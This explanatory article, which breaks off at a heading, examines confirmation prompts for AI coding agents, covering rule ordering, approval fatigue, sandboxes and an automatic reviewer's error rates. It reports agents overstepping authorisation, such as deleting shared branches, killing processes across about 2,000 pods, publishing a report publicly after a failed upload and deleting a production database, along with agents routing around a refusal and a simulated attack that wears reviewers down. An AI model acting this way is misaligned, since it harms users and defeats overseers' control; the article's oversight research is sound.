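# Confirmation prompts for AI agents: risk tiers, displayed context and approval scope

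## What a confirmation prompt does in an agent's work

A confirmation prompt is a message that halts an AI agent until a person allows or refuses its proposed action. In a coding agent, the prompt usually takes up a few lines of the terminal and appears when the agent is about to do something like install a package or delete a file. Agents that handle email or operate a web browser can show similar messages before they send or submit something. Phone apps also request permission, but only for a few fixed things, such as the camera or the location. A coding agent can propose any command that its user could type, so the user often faces a request they have never seen before.

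An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as running a shell command in a given directory. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

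The software around the model is usually called the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer of Claude Code, its coding agent, that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. Confirmation prompts are also part of the harness. A user can write "never delete anything without asking me" into the model's instructions, and the model will probably comply, but nothing forces it to. A check in the harness runs regardless of what the model has concluded. Anthropic explains in its permissions documentation that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

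### One command, from proposal to result

Suppose a developer is short of disk space and asks a coding agent to free some up in a project. The agent looks around and proposes this command:

`find . -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete`

`find .` searches the current directory and every directory below it. `-name "*.log"` selects only entries whose names end in `.log`, and `-mtime +7` narrows these to entries last modified at least eight days ago, because `find` ignores fractions of a day. `-delete` then removes every match immediately, with no trash folder to restore from.

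This may be routine housekeeping, but the command gives a pattern instead of a list of files, so the developer can't tell from it how many files match, how much space she would get back, or whether anyone needs them. Some `.log` files are disposable because the next build will recreate them. Others might be sample data that the project's tests read, or the only record of a failure that a colleague is still investigating. Even with the age filter, the command can still match files that people use, because the filter checks when a file last changed, not when someone last read it.

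A developer is also unlikely to catch an agent's mistake later, when reviewing its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, separates the review of actions from the review of code because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the resulting code. For example, projects commonly tell version control to ignore log files. If an agent deletes log files in such a project, the list of changes won't show it.

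When the model proposes a call, the harness checks its rules before prompting the user. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the order for Claude Code. Hooks, which are small programs that a user or organisation installs to inspect calls, run first and can block a call. The harness then checks deny rules, which block matching calls, and ask rules, which require confirmation. Next it applies the session's permission mode. One mode approves almost every call that reaches this step, another approves file edits, and the default mode passes the call to the next step. The harness then looks for an allow rule, a stored pattern that lets matching calls run without a prompt. If none of these steps decides the call, it goes to the user, or to a function that an application developer has written to answer for the user.

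In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before file edits and shell commands, but by default it treats an ordinary `find` command as read-only and runs it without asking. Adding `-delete` to the command triggers a prompt, even if the developer has stored a rule that allows `find` commands in general. A reviewer would want to see the full list of matching files, which the command alone doesn't show. The agent could have obtained that list without a prompt by running the same command without `-delete`.

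Other harnesses check their rules in a different order, which can change the outcome. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and refers everything else to a human. Docker's agent software follows a similar sequence, in which an ask rule does not override a matching allow rule as it does in Claude Code. A user who allows all `git` commands but wants to confirm each `git push` would therefore get a prompt from Claude Code but not from Docker's software, even though the two configurations look the same.

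If the developer approves, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which continues the task. In Claude Code, if she refuses and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the denial and keeps working. Refusing without a comment ends the turn if the prompt came from the main conversation. An agent that continues will often try another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites an interviewee who refused several requests, watched the agent take a different approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. Similarly, the developer who refuses the `find` command might next see a proposal to remove the same logs by name, because her refusal covered only one tool call, though she may have meant something broader.

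### The choices inside a prompt

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, which appears when an agent tries to run a project's tests. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is the shell that runs the command) and contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval. The user has four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands beginning with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions; and no.

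Someone had to make at least four separate design decisions to arrive at that box, and each could have gone another way.

The trigger determines whether the prompt appears. A harness can prompt the user about every action, about those that match a list of dangerous patterns, or about those it estimates to be risky. It can also prompt only when an action would go outside a sandbox, an enforced limit on what the agent can reach. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish the sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, from approval, which determines when it must ask.

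The displayed context is everything the reviewer sees about the action. For the log deletion, that is at most a command and a five-word gloss. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that the agents they surveyed vary widely in what they display. Some prompts ask for permission and give no context. Others show the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a line-by-line view of file changes or an outline of the whole plan. The fuller displays mostly accompany file edits and plans, while most everyday prompts show a command on a single line, as the prompt for the log deletion normally would.

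Prompts also differ in the responses they accept. At minimum, the reviewer can allow or deny the action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action before approving it, and Devin, another coding agent, accepts comments on its plans. If the developer could edit the command, she could remove `-delete` and get her list of files, instead of having to refuse and explain.

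Finally, an answer has an approval scope, which is the set of later actions it also covers and how long it covers them. Scope can differ between types of action within one product. According to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" lasts permanently for a shell command in a given project, but only until the end of the session for file edits.

These decisions are separable in principle, so it is possible to examine how each one affects the reviewer. But they also interact. For example, seeing a one-line command may give the reviewer enough information to approve it once, but far too little to approve it permanently.

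### How common the prompts are

Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems and found runtime approval, their term for this kind of prompt, in 15 of them as of April 2026. Only boundaries, such as permitted directories or network addresses, were more common, appearing in 16 systems. They argue from these figures that companies have independently concluded that people must stay in the loop, and that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

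The count is good evidence that prompts are a standard feature, but it doesn't measure how often users see them. Claude Code is among the systems with runtime approval, yet its newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where the second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Users can still write rules that force a prompt, but a new user who keeps the default settings may see few. The claim that the industry has settled on human approval now looks weaker than it did in April.

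Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four asked the user for permission at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking. They also set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without prompting them. They reproduced this result on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic.

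### Two errors and an interruption

A reviewer answering a prompt can make the mistake of approving a harmful action or refusing a wanted one. The unsafe approval rate measures the first error as the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that the reviewer approves. The second error lowers the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless, wanted proposals that the reviewer approves. A perfect reviewer would have an unsafe approval rate of 0 percent and a legitimate approval rate of 100 percent.

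Judging a prompt requires the approval rates for both harmful and wanted proposals, because either one alone is trivially easy to perfect. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 2 of them harmful. With the existing prompt, the reviewer approves 1 of the 2 harmful proposals and 96 of the 98 wanted ones. A redesigned prompt with red text and a stern warning frightens the reviewer, who then approves none of the harmful proposals and only 40 of the wanted ones. The unsafe approval rate falls from 50 percent to zero, but the reviewer rejects 56 more wanted proposals to stop one more harmful one. The reviewer is also no better at telling them apart, since the gap between the two approval rates narrows from 48 percentage points to 41.

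A prompt that makes people refuse everything is a failure, however good its safety figure looks, because it protects them only as well as not running the agent and takes more of their time. Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates either, because in the same invented case, someone who approves all 100 proposals unread is right 98 times.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how to tie an approval to an action's real effects, reports how often approvers refused attacks and, separately, how often they refused "benign near misses," which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Language models standing in for human approvers wrongly refused 16 percent of the near misses, or about 2 percent excluding what the paper treats as a placeholder artifact. Human approvers may err quite differently from these models.

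The log deletion command alone doesn't show whether it should run. It would be harmful in a project where one old log is the only record of an outage, but welcome in a project full of build debris. Wang and colleagues use a similar case, the deletion of all `.tmp` files in a project directory, to argue that pattern matching cannot settle whether an action is safe, because the answer depends on how the user has organised the project and works in it. They conclude that only the human can say what the human intended. That seems right, but intent isn't enough. The developer knows that she wants disk space and doesn't want to lose anything important, but she doesn't know which files the pattern will match. Her approval is reliable evidence about the deletion only if something supplies the missing facts.

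A third drawback is interruption, which affects even a reviewer who never errs. She has to leave her own work, reconstruct what the agent is doing and answer before it can go on. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports an average of 0.75 prompts per task for the designs it tested, using simulated approvers and 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Wang and colleagues write that a single job in Claude Code, such as restructuring a project's login module, can set off dozens, though they offer this as an illustration, not a measured count. Much of the difference presumably comes from the length of the task and how many kinds of action the harness prompts for.

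Interruptions also make the first error more likely, since people tend to look less closely as prompts recur, and some turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and the files they handle, found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking, and accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Reports of trouble can't be used to estimate what fraction of all users do this. For those who do, the harness no longer shows anyone harmful proposals, and the log deletion would run without a prompt.

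## How reviewers respond as prompts repeat

Leaving permission prompts on doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

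The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent, and approved it in the rest. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

Anthropic adds that the automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the automatic reviewer allowed. Subtracting those 6 from the 143 commands that testers blocked leaves 137 that both blocked. Also by subtraction, both allowed 110 commands.

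| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table gives little support to the argument that people should review commands because they catch what software misses. The automatic reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of them, about 5 percent. They stopped about 15 percent of the 937 commands that the automatic reviewer also blocked. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the automatic reviewer's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so presumably some commands were harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. However, these testers answered prompts throughout the session. Someone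 who saw only a few a day might read them more closely, but the experiment didn't test that.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's block rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts, would produce this pattern. But even at their early rate, the testers would have approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so repetition within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. The rest must have other causes, such as habits the testers brought with them, commands they couldn't interpret, or having nothing to lose.

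### Weak points in the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which offers some protection against bias. But the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give their number. If a few commands recurred across many sessions, the experiment tested the automatic reviewer on only a few distinct problems, and the 89 percent figure would be less certain than the sample of 1,053 people suggests.

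The announcement also omits how often the testers and the automatic reviewer approved legitimate commands. A reviewer that blocked 89 percent of all commands, safe or dangerous, would catch as many dangerous ones. Such indiscriminate blocking is unlikely here, because Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The reviewer also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic took both measurements itself, before the August announcement and on different actions, so the 0.4 percent can't be directly paired with the 89 percent.

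The same post says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how the testers actually reviewed commands, not how well a careful person could review them.

The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users. They weren't working on their own code, and someone who believes an environment is disposable may reasonably approve a deletion there that she would refuse on her own machine. They may also have wanted to finish the coding task they were being paid for. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Their expertise is also unclear, which matters because someone who can't read a shell command will miss the danger however carefully she reviews it. The announcement describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in a chart caption.

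Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, which is realistic in that real dangers are also rare, but it means the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. The announcement doesn't specify whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. Someone who approves without reading gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth. Some tasks may also generate more prompts and attract a different kind of tester. Testers who saw the dangerous prompt late could therefore have been less attentive from the start.

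That group can't have been very large, either. At most about 300 testers can have seen the dangerous command after 50 prompts if block rates of 17 percent and 5 percent averaged out at 13.6, assuming that the rate in between lay between those two figures. At 5 percent, that means at most about 15 people in the group blocked the command. An experiment that gave everyone the same tasks and placed the dangerous prompt at random would show much more clearly how far attention falls.

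Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode, and both percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

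The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He did not dispute the testers' results, but he noted that automatic review still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

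### Smaller experiments with both error rates

Two independent experiments measured approvals of harmful and harmless proposals, and people did considerably better in both. Neither repeats Anthropic's design.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them harmful. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55.0 percent of the harmful proposals and 91.7 percent of the harmless ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one condition, 34 participants had to allow or deny all 18 of the assistant's actions, 7 of which went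 beyond what the user had asked for. They approved 40.3 percent of the actions that went too far and 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

| | Anthropic's testers | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Yan, every action approved by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 20 | 34 |
| Harmful or forbidden proposals per person | 1 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Unsafe approval rate | 86.4% | 55.0% | 40.3% |
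| Legitimate approval rate | Not reported | 91.7% | 94.1% |

Much of the gap probably comes from how often proposals were harmful. When half of them are, a participant who notices one has good reason to look for the next. Reviewing was also the participants' whole job in these two experiments, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. The harms also differed, since Yan's forbidden actions included calling an airport to confirm a flight, which few people would call dangerous.

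Yan's participants clearly paid some attention to what the prompts described. They approved the airport call 88.2 percent of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 20.6 percent of the time. People who clicked through without reading would have approved both equally often. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues may have been attentive too. Attentive reviewers could still miss the harm because the conventional prompt left out the user's original restrictions and the agent's earlier steps, which they often needed to recognise it. But both experiments ended after fewer than 20 prompts, so neither tested how people respond after 50.

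### Why a 97 percent approval rate is ambiguous

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic acknowledges there that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The earlier Anthropic engineering post gave a figure of 93 percent, and *Let the Agent Do It?* cites that post as a report of approval fatigue.

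The rate can't establish that by itself. Let *h* be the share of prompts that propose something harmful, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate. Then:

overall approval rate = *h* × *U* + (1 − *h*) × *L*

Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who refuses every harmful proposal and approves 98 percent of the harmless ones has an overall approval rate of 97 percent. So does a reviewer who approves every harmful proposal and 97 percent of the harmless ones. Harmful proposals are too rare to affect the overall rate much, so planting a known danger, as in the tester experiment, is more informative than counting approvals in ordinary use.

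Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts in ordinary use, so they can't be refusing much more than 3 percent of the harmless ones. Late in a session, the testers refused about 5 percent of dangerous commands. If they refused ordinary commands about as often as Claude Code users do, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from ordinary ones. That comparison is loose, because the testers and the users are different groups.

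The rise from 93 to 97 percent doesn't necessarily mean that attention fell. The agent may have improved and proposed fewer unwanted actions. Users who disliked prompts may also have switched to auto mode, leaving a different group to answer the rest. Anthropic doesn't explain the change.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, a far higher rate than for other prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. The rate shows that users don't approve everything they see, but the difference could have several other causes.

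A plan gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does. A user who dislikes one step out of ten may reject the whole plan just to get a revised version, which is part of drafting and has little to do with safety. A command to run the project's tests leaves little to revise. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, while a prompt to approve a command often arrives after she has turned to something else. People who ask for a plan may also be those who like to review.

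Plans are also easier to judge, partly because they come with the fuller displays that Wang and colleagues found most command prompts lack. A user can compare a plan in English with what she wanted, but may not be able to do that with a line of shell code. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant equally harmful proposals in plans and in commands and show both to the same people.

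### What users say about their own attention

The survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people don't always notice or admit such a change. One interviewee said having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

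In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported worse results from a much smaller group. Only 3 of their 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" option just to make prompts go away. They recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and 16 people are too few to give a reliable percentage. Still, many people in both groups admitted to not reading the prompts.

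Some of this inattention is selective. In the larger survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. This is sensible if reviewers can recognise such requests at a glance, but a reviewer who skims prompts to decide which to read closely can miss a risky one. The developer from the earlier example would have to notice `-delete` at the end of a `find` command, after a session in which most `find` commands were harmless searches.

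### Habituation before agents

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that repeats without consequence. Security researchers studied it in dialogs and warnings long before AI agents asked for permission. Hossain and colleagues cite three of those studies to argue that approval prompts have the same problems.

In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, and less likely when it used polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs blindly. If so, people can be habituated to a prompt they have never seen, which might help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly even early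 in their sessions.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, before installation. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list. Only 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant, so paying attention would not have been enough for most of them to make an informed choice.

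*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found more encouraging results in data on more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about problems with a site's encrypted connection, but 70.2 percent of Chrome's. People heeded most kinds of warning most of the time, and the large difference between browsers suggests that design can affect whether they do.

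Users probably find it harder to stay attentive to an agent's prompts than to browser warnings or Android permission requests. A browser shows a security warning when it detects a sign of trouble, and a user who heeds it usually misses only one page. A harness that asks before ordinary actions produces many prompts in a row when nothing is wrong, and refusing one delays work the user wants done. Android's permissions came from a fixed list that a user could in principle learn, whereas an agent can propose a new command every time. The prompt around the command still looks the same, so it can become familiar to users even when the command is new.

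An agent's user has one advantage over someone installing an app. She set the task, so she can ask whether an action fits it, while the person installing an app has no comparable record of what the app should be doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3 percent of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that did not align with the task.

The three earlier studies support the claim that people often accept dialogs without reading or understanding them. None of them followed one person through dozens of prompts in a single sitting, so they don't show how many agent prompts it takes before attention falls.

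### Trust, workload and the reviewer's other job

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Across ten stages of reviewing experience, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

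The pull requests did not get smaller over the period, and approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell. Yu and colleagues therefore doubt that reviewers had become more lenient in general or that the changes had become easier to review. They consider three other explanations: reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had stopped inspecting the code as closely. They favour the last because reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers who still inspected every line would also reject and comment less if they found fewer problems, and the study did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

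Reviewing a pull request also differs from answering a prompt because the work is finished, no agent is waiting, and the reviewer has set aside time to review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which would be far too long for a permission prompt. But it is just as hard to tell trust from habituation when people answer prompts. A developer who has approved 300 harmless commands has good reason to think the next one is probably harmless too. Approving it without reading may be a reasonable bet if the worst outcome is a lost build folder, but a terrible one if the command can reach a production database.

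Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on earlier automation research to argue that reviewing an agent is inherently difficult. Reviewers have their own goal to pursue while also checking the agent's steps, foreseeing the consequences and keeping track of its plan. People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when these are wrong, and to monitor a system less closely when it rarely needs them. Over longer periods they may lose the skills needed to step in. This is a position paper with no new experiment, but it offers an explanation for failure on the very first prompt, since a tester absorbed in a coding task may read the command only as an obstacle to finishing it.

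Sometimes the prompt doesn't show the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports of file problems to uninformative approvals. One involved the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a fully alert reviewer could approve it. Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the results of Anthropic's experiment, at least if the planted commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says.

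*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how a reviewer's reliability falls as prompts accumulate. Turan knew of no measured curve for the review of agent actions, so he assumed one. His simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of prompts, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further prompt, to a minimum of 20 percent. He applied this to 125 coding actions that he had labelled by hand, most of them difficult to judge. With a capacity of 25 prompts, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the system prompted for every action. The best setting prompted for 64 percent of actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Prompting for fewer actions was safer in the simulation because it saved some of the reviewer's attention for the actions that needed it.

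That result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan says. Anthropic's later figures suggest that the curve was too optimistic. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, less than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when fully exhausted. Real reviewers may have less attention to lose than Turan assumes, so reducing the number of prompts may help less than in the simulation.

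Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer down. When the system asked the reviewer to confirm 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time. When it asked for confirmation of only 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so an attacker facing reviewers like them would have little need to add harmless actions.

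## Choosing which actions interrupt the user

Reviewers miss so much that a harness has to be selective about what it shows them. Most harnesses sort actions into risk tiers, and an action's tier determines whether the harness runs it silently, asks the user, or refuses.

### What puts an action in a tier

Whether an agent should interrupt the user before an action depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action, how much it can affect, where it sends data, and whether the user asked for it.

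Whether an action is reversible depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. `git reset --hard` discards changes that a developer hasn't committed to version control, so it does no damage when there are no uncommitted changes. Anthropic now gives the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode the state of the repository before it evaluates such a command.

Reach is the number of files, machines or people an action can affect. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Killing one process that it had started would have been routine.

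An ordinary action can become a leak if it sends data to the wrong place. In another Anthropic incident, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, according to *Running Codex safely*.

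The hardest thing to judge is whether the user asked for an action, because people phrase requests loosely. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* counts only specific requests as authorisation, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

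A harness can't just add these properties up, because one of them may be reason enough to interrupt the user. Nobody can unsend an email, for example, even if it affects few people. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed a platform manager at Garner Health who had configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Gusto told her that he checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, but they show users setting their own tiers based on whether an action can be undone and whether it affects other people.

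The log deletion from the running example, `find . -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete`, belongs in the tier that requires user confirmation. It affects only one project directory and sends no data anywhere, but `-delete` is permanent, and version control can't restore log files that it ignores. The developer also asked for disk space, not for the removal of logs.

If the files have a backup, the action can move to the tier of actions that run silently, since a mistake would only take time to fix. The backup must include files that version control ignores, be recent enough to contain these logs, and be stored where the agent can't access it. The harness also needs a way to confirm that the backup exists, which is easiest if the harness made it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, uses a harness that rolls back a command if the approver blocks it. Such a harness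 can move many file operations into a lower tier, though it can't recall a message that the agent has already sent.

### Fixed rules

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of deny, ask and allow rules. The same tool call always gets the same result, and the agent can't change it by arguing.

Rules are the most dependable way to set a boundary. In Claude Code, ask and deny rules run before the automatic reviewer, which can't overrule them. A user can instead type "don't push until I review" into the conversation, and the reviewer will block pushes. But Anthropic warns that this boundary can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it.

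Rules are limited because they match the text of a command instead of its effect. Engineers at Nuro, a company that develops autonomous vehicles, deny recursive deletes outright. A rule that blocks `rm -r` would miss the log deletion, which also deletes files in every subdirectory but uses `find`. A rule that matches text also can't account for whether the files are backed up. Anyone who writes rules has to choose between prompting for many harmless deletions and missing some harmful ones.

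### A sandbox boundary

A harness can also let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when the agent needs access outside it. Codex works this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. Commands that can run within those limits need no review. If a command needs more access, Codex requests an escalation, and the user or an automatic reviewer decides whether to allow it.

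Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. The figure is the company's own and measures only the number of prompts, so it doesn't show whether users should have refused any of the prompts that were eliminated.

For example, in a sandbox that lets the agent write to the project, deleting the logs never crosses the boundary, so Codex would normally do it without a prompt, even if one of the logs were the only record of an outage. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach and where data goes, but it doesn't prevent irreversible damage inside the boundary or check whether an action is what the user asked for.

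The sandbox boundary also has to be in the right place. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues trace to a sandbox configuration that gave a development task write access to production. In everyday use, according to Anthropic's engineering post, each new capability needs configuring, and work that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

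### An automatic reviewer

An automatic reviewer, unlike a fixed rule, can consider the user's request and the command's likely effect. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, and Anthropic describes how it sorts actions.

In auto mode, actions that only read, such as searching files, run without review. So do actions that match the user's allow rules, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Edits to files inside the project also skip the reviewer because the user can inspect them later through version control. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

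It works in two stages. A fast filter, prompted to err towards blocking, outputs yes or no in a single token. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same material again, with reasoning before producing a decision.

That material consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, plus the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. As a result, the reviewer can't check some facts. Suppose the agent in the running example first lists the matching logs, then proposes deleting them. The reviewer sees both commands but not the list. It would see a backup mentioned in the developer's message, but not one that appeared only in a directory listing the agent had read.

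Anthropic measured the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised | 52 | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent represents only about nine actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated a request such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force-push the user never mentioned.

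In auto mode, users can override some blocks but not others. Soft denials cover destructive actions, which the reviewer allows if a stored exception applies or the user has specifically asked for them. Hard denials apply regardless of what the user says. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

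After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual prompts. If the agent is running without an interface, nobody can answer those prompts, so the harness ends the run.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger that fallback. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session would need about 5,000 calls, on average, to accumulate twenty wrongful blocks. Three in a row would be very unlikely if errors were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying a misunderstood task could produce them quickly.

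### Tests of automatic review

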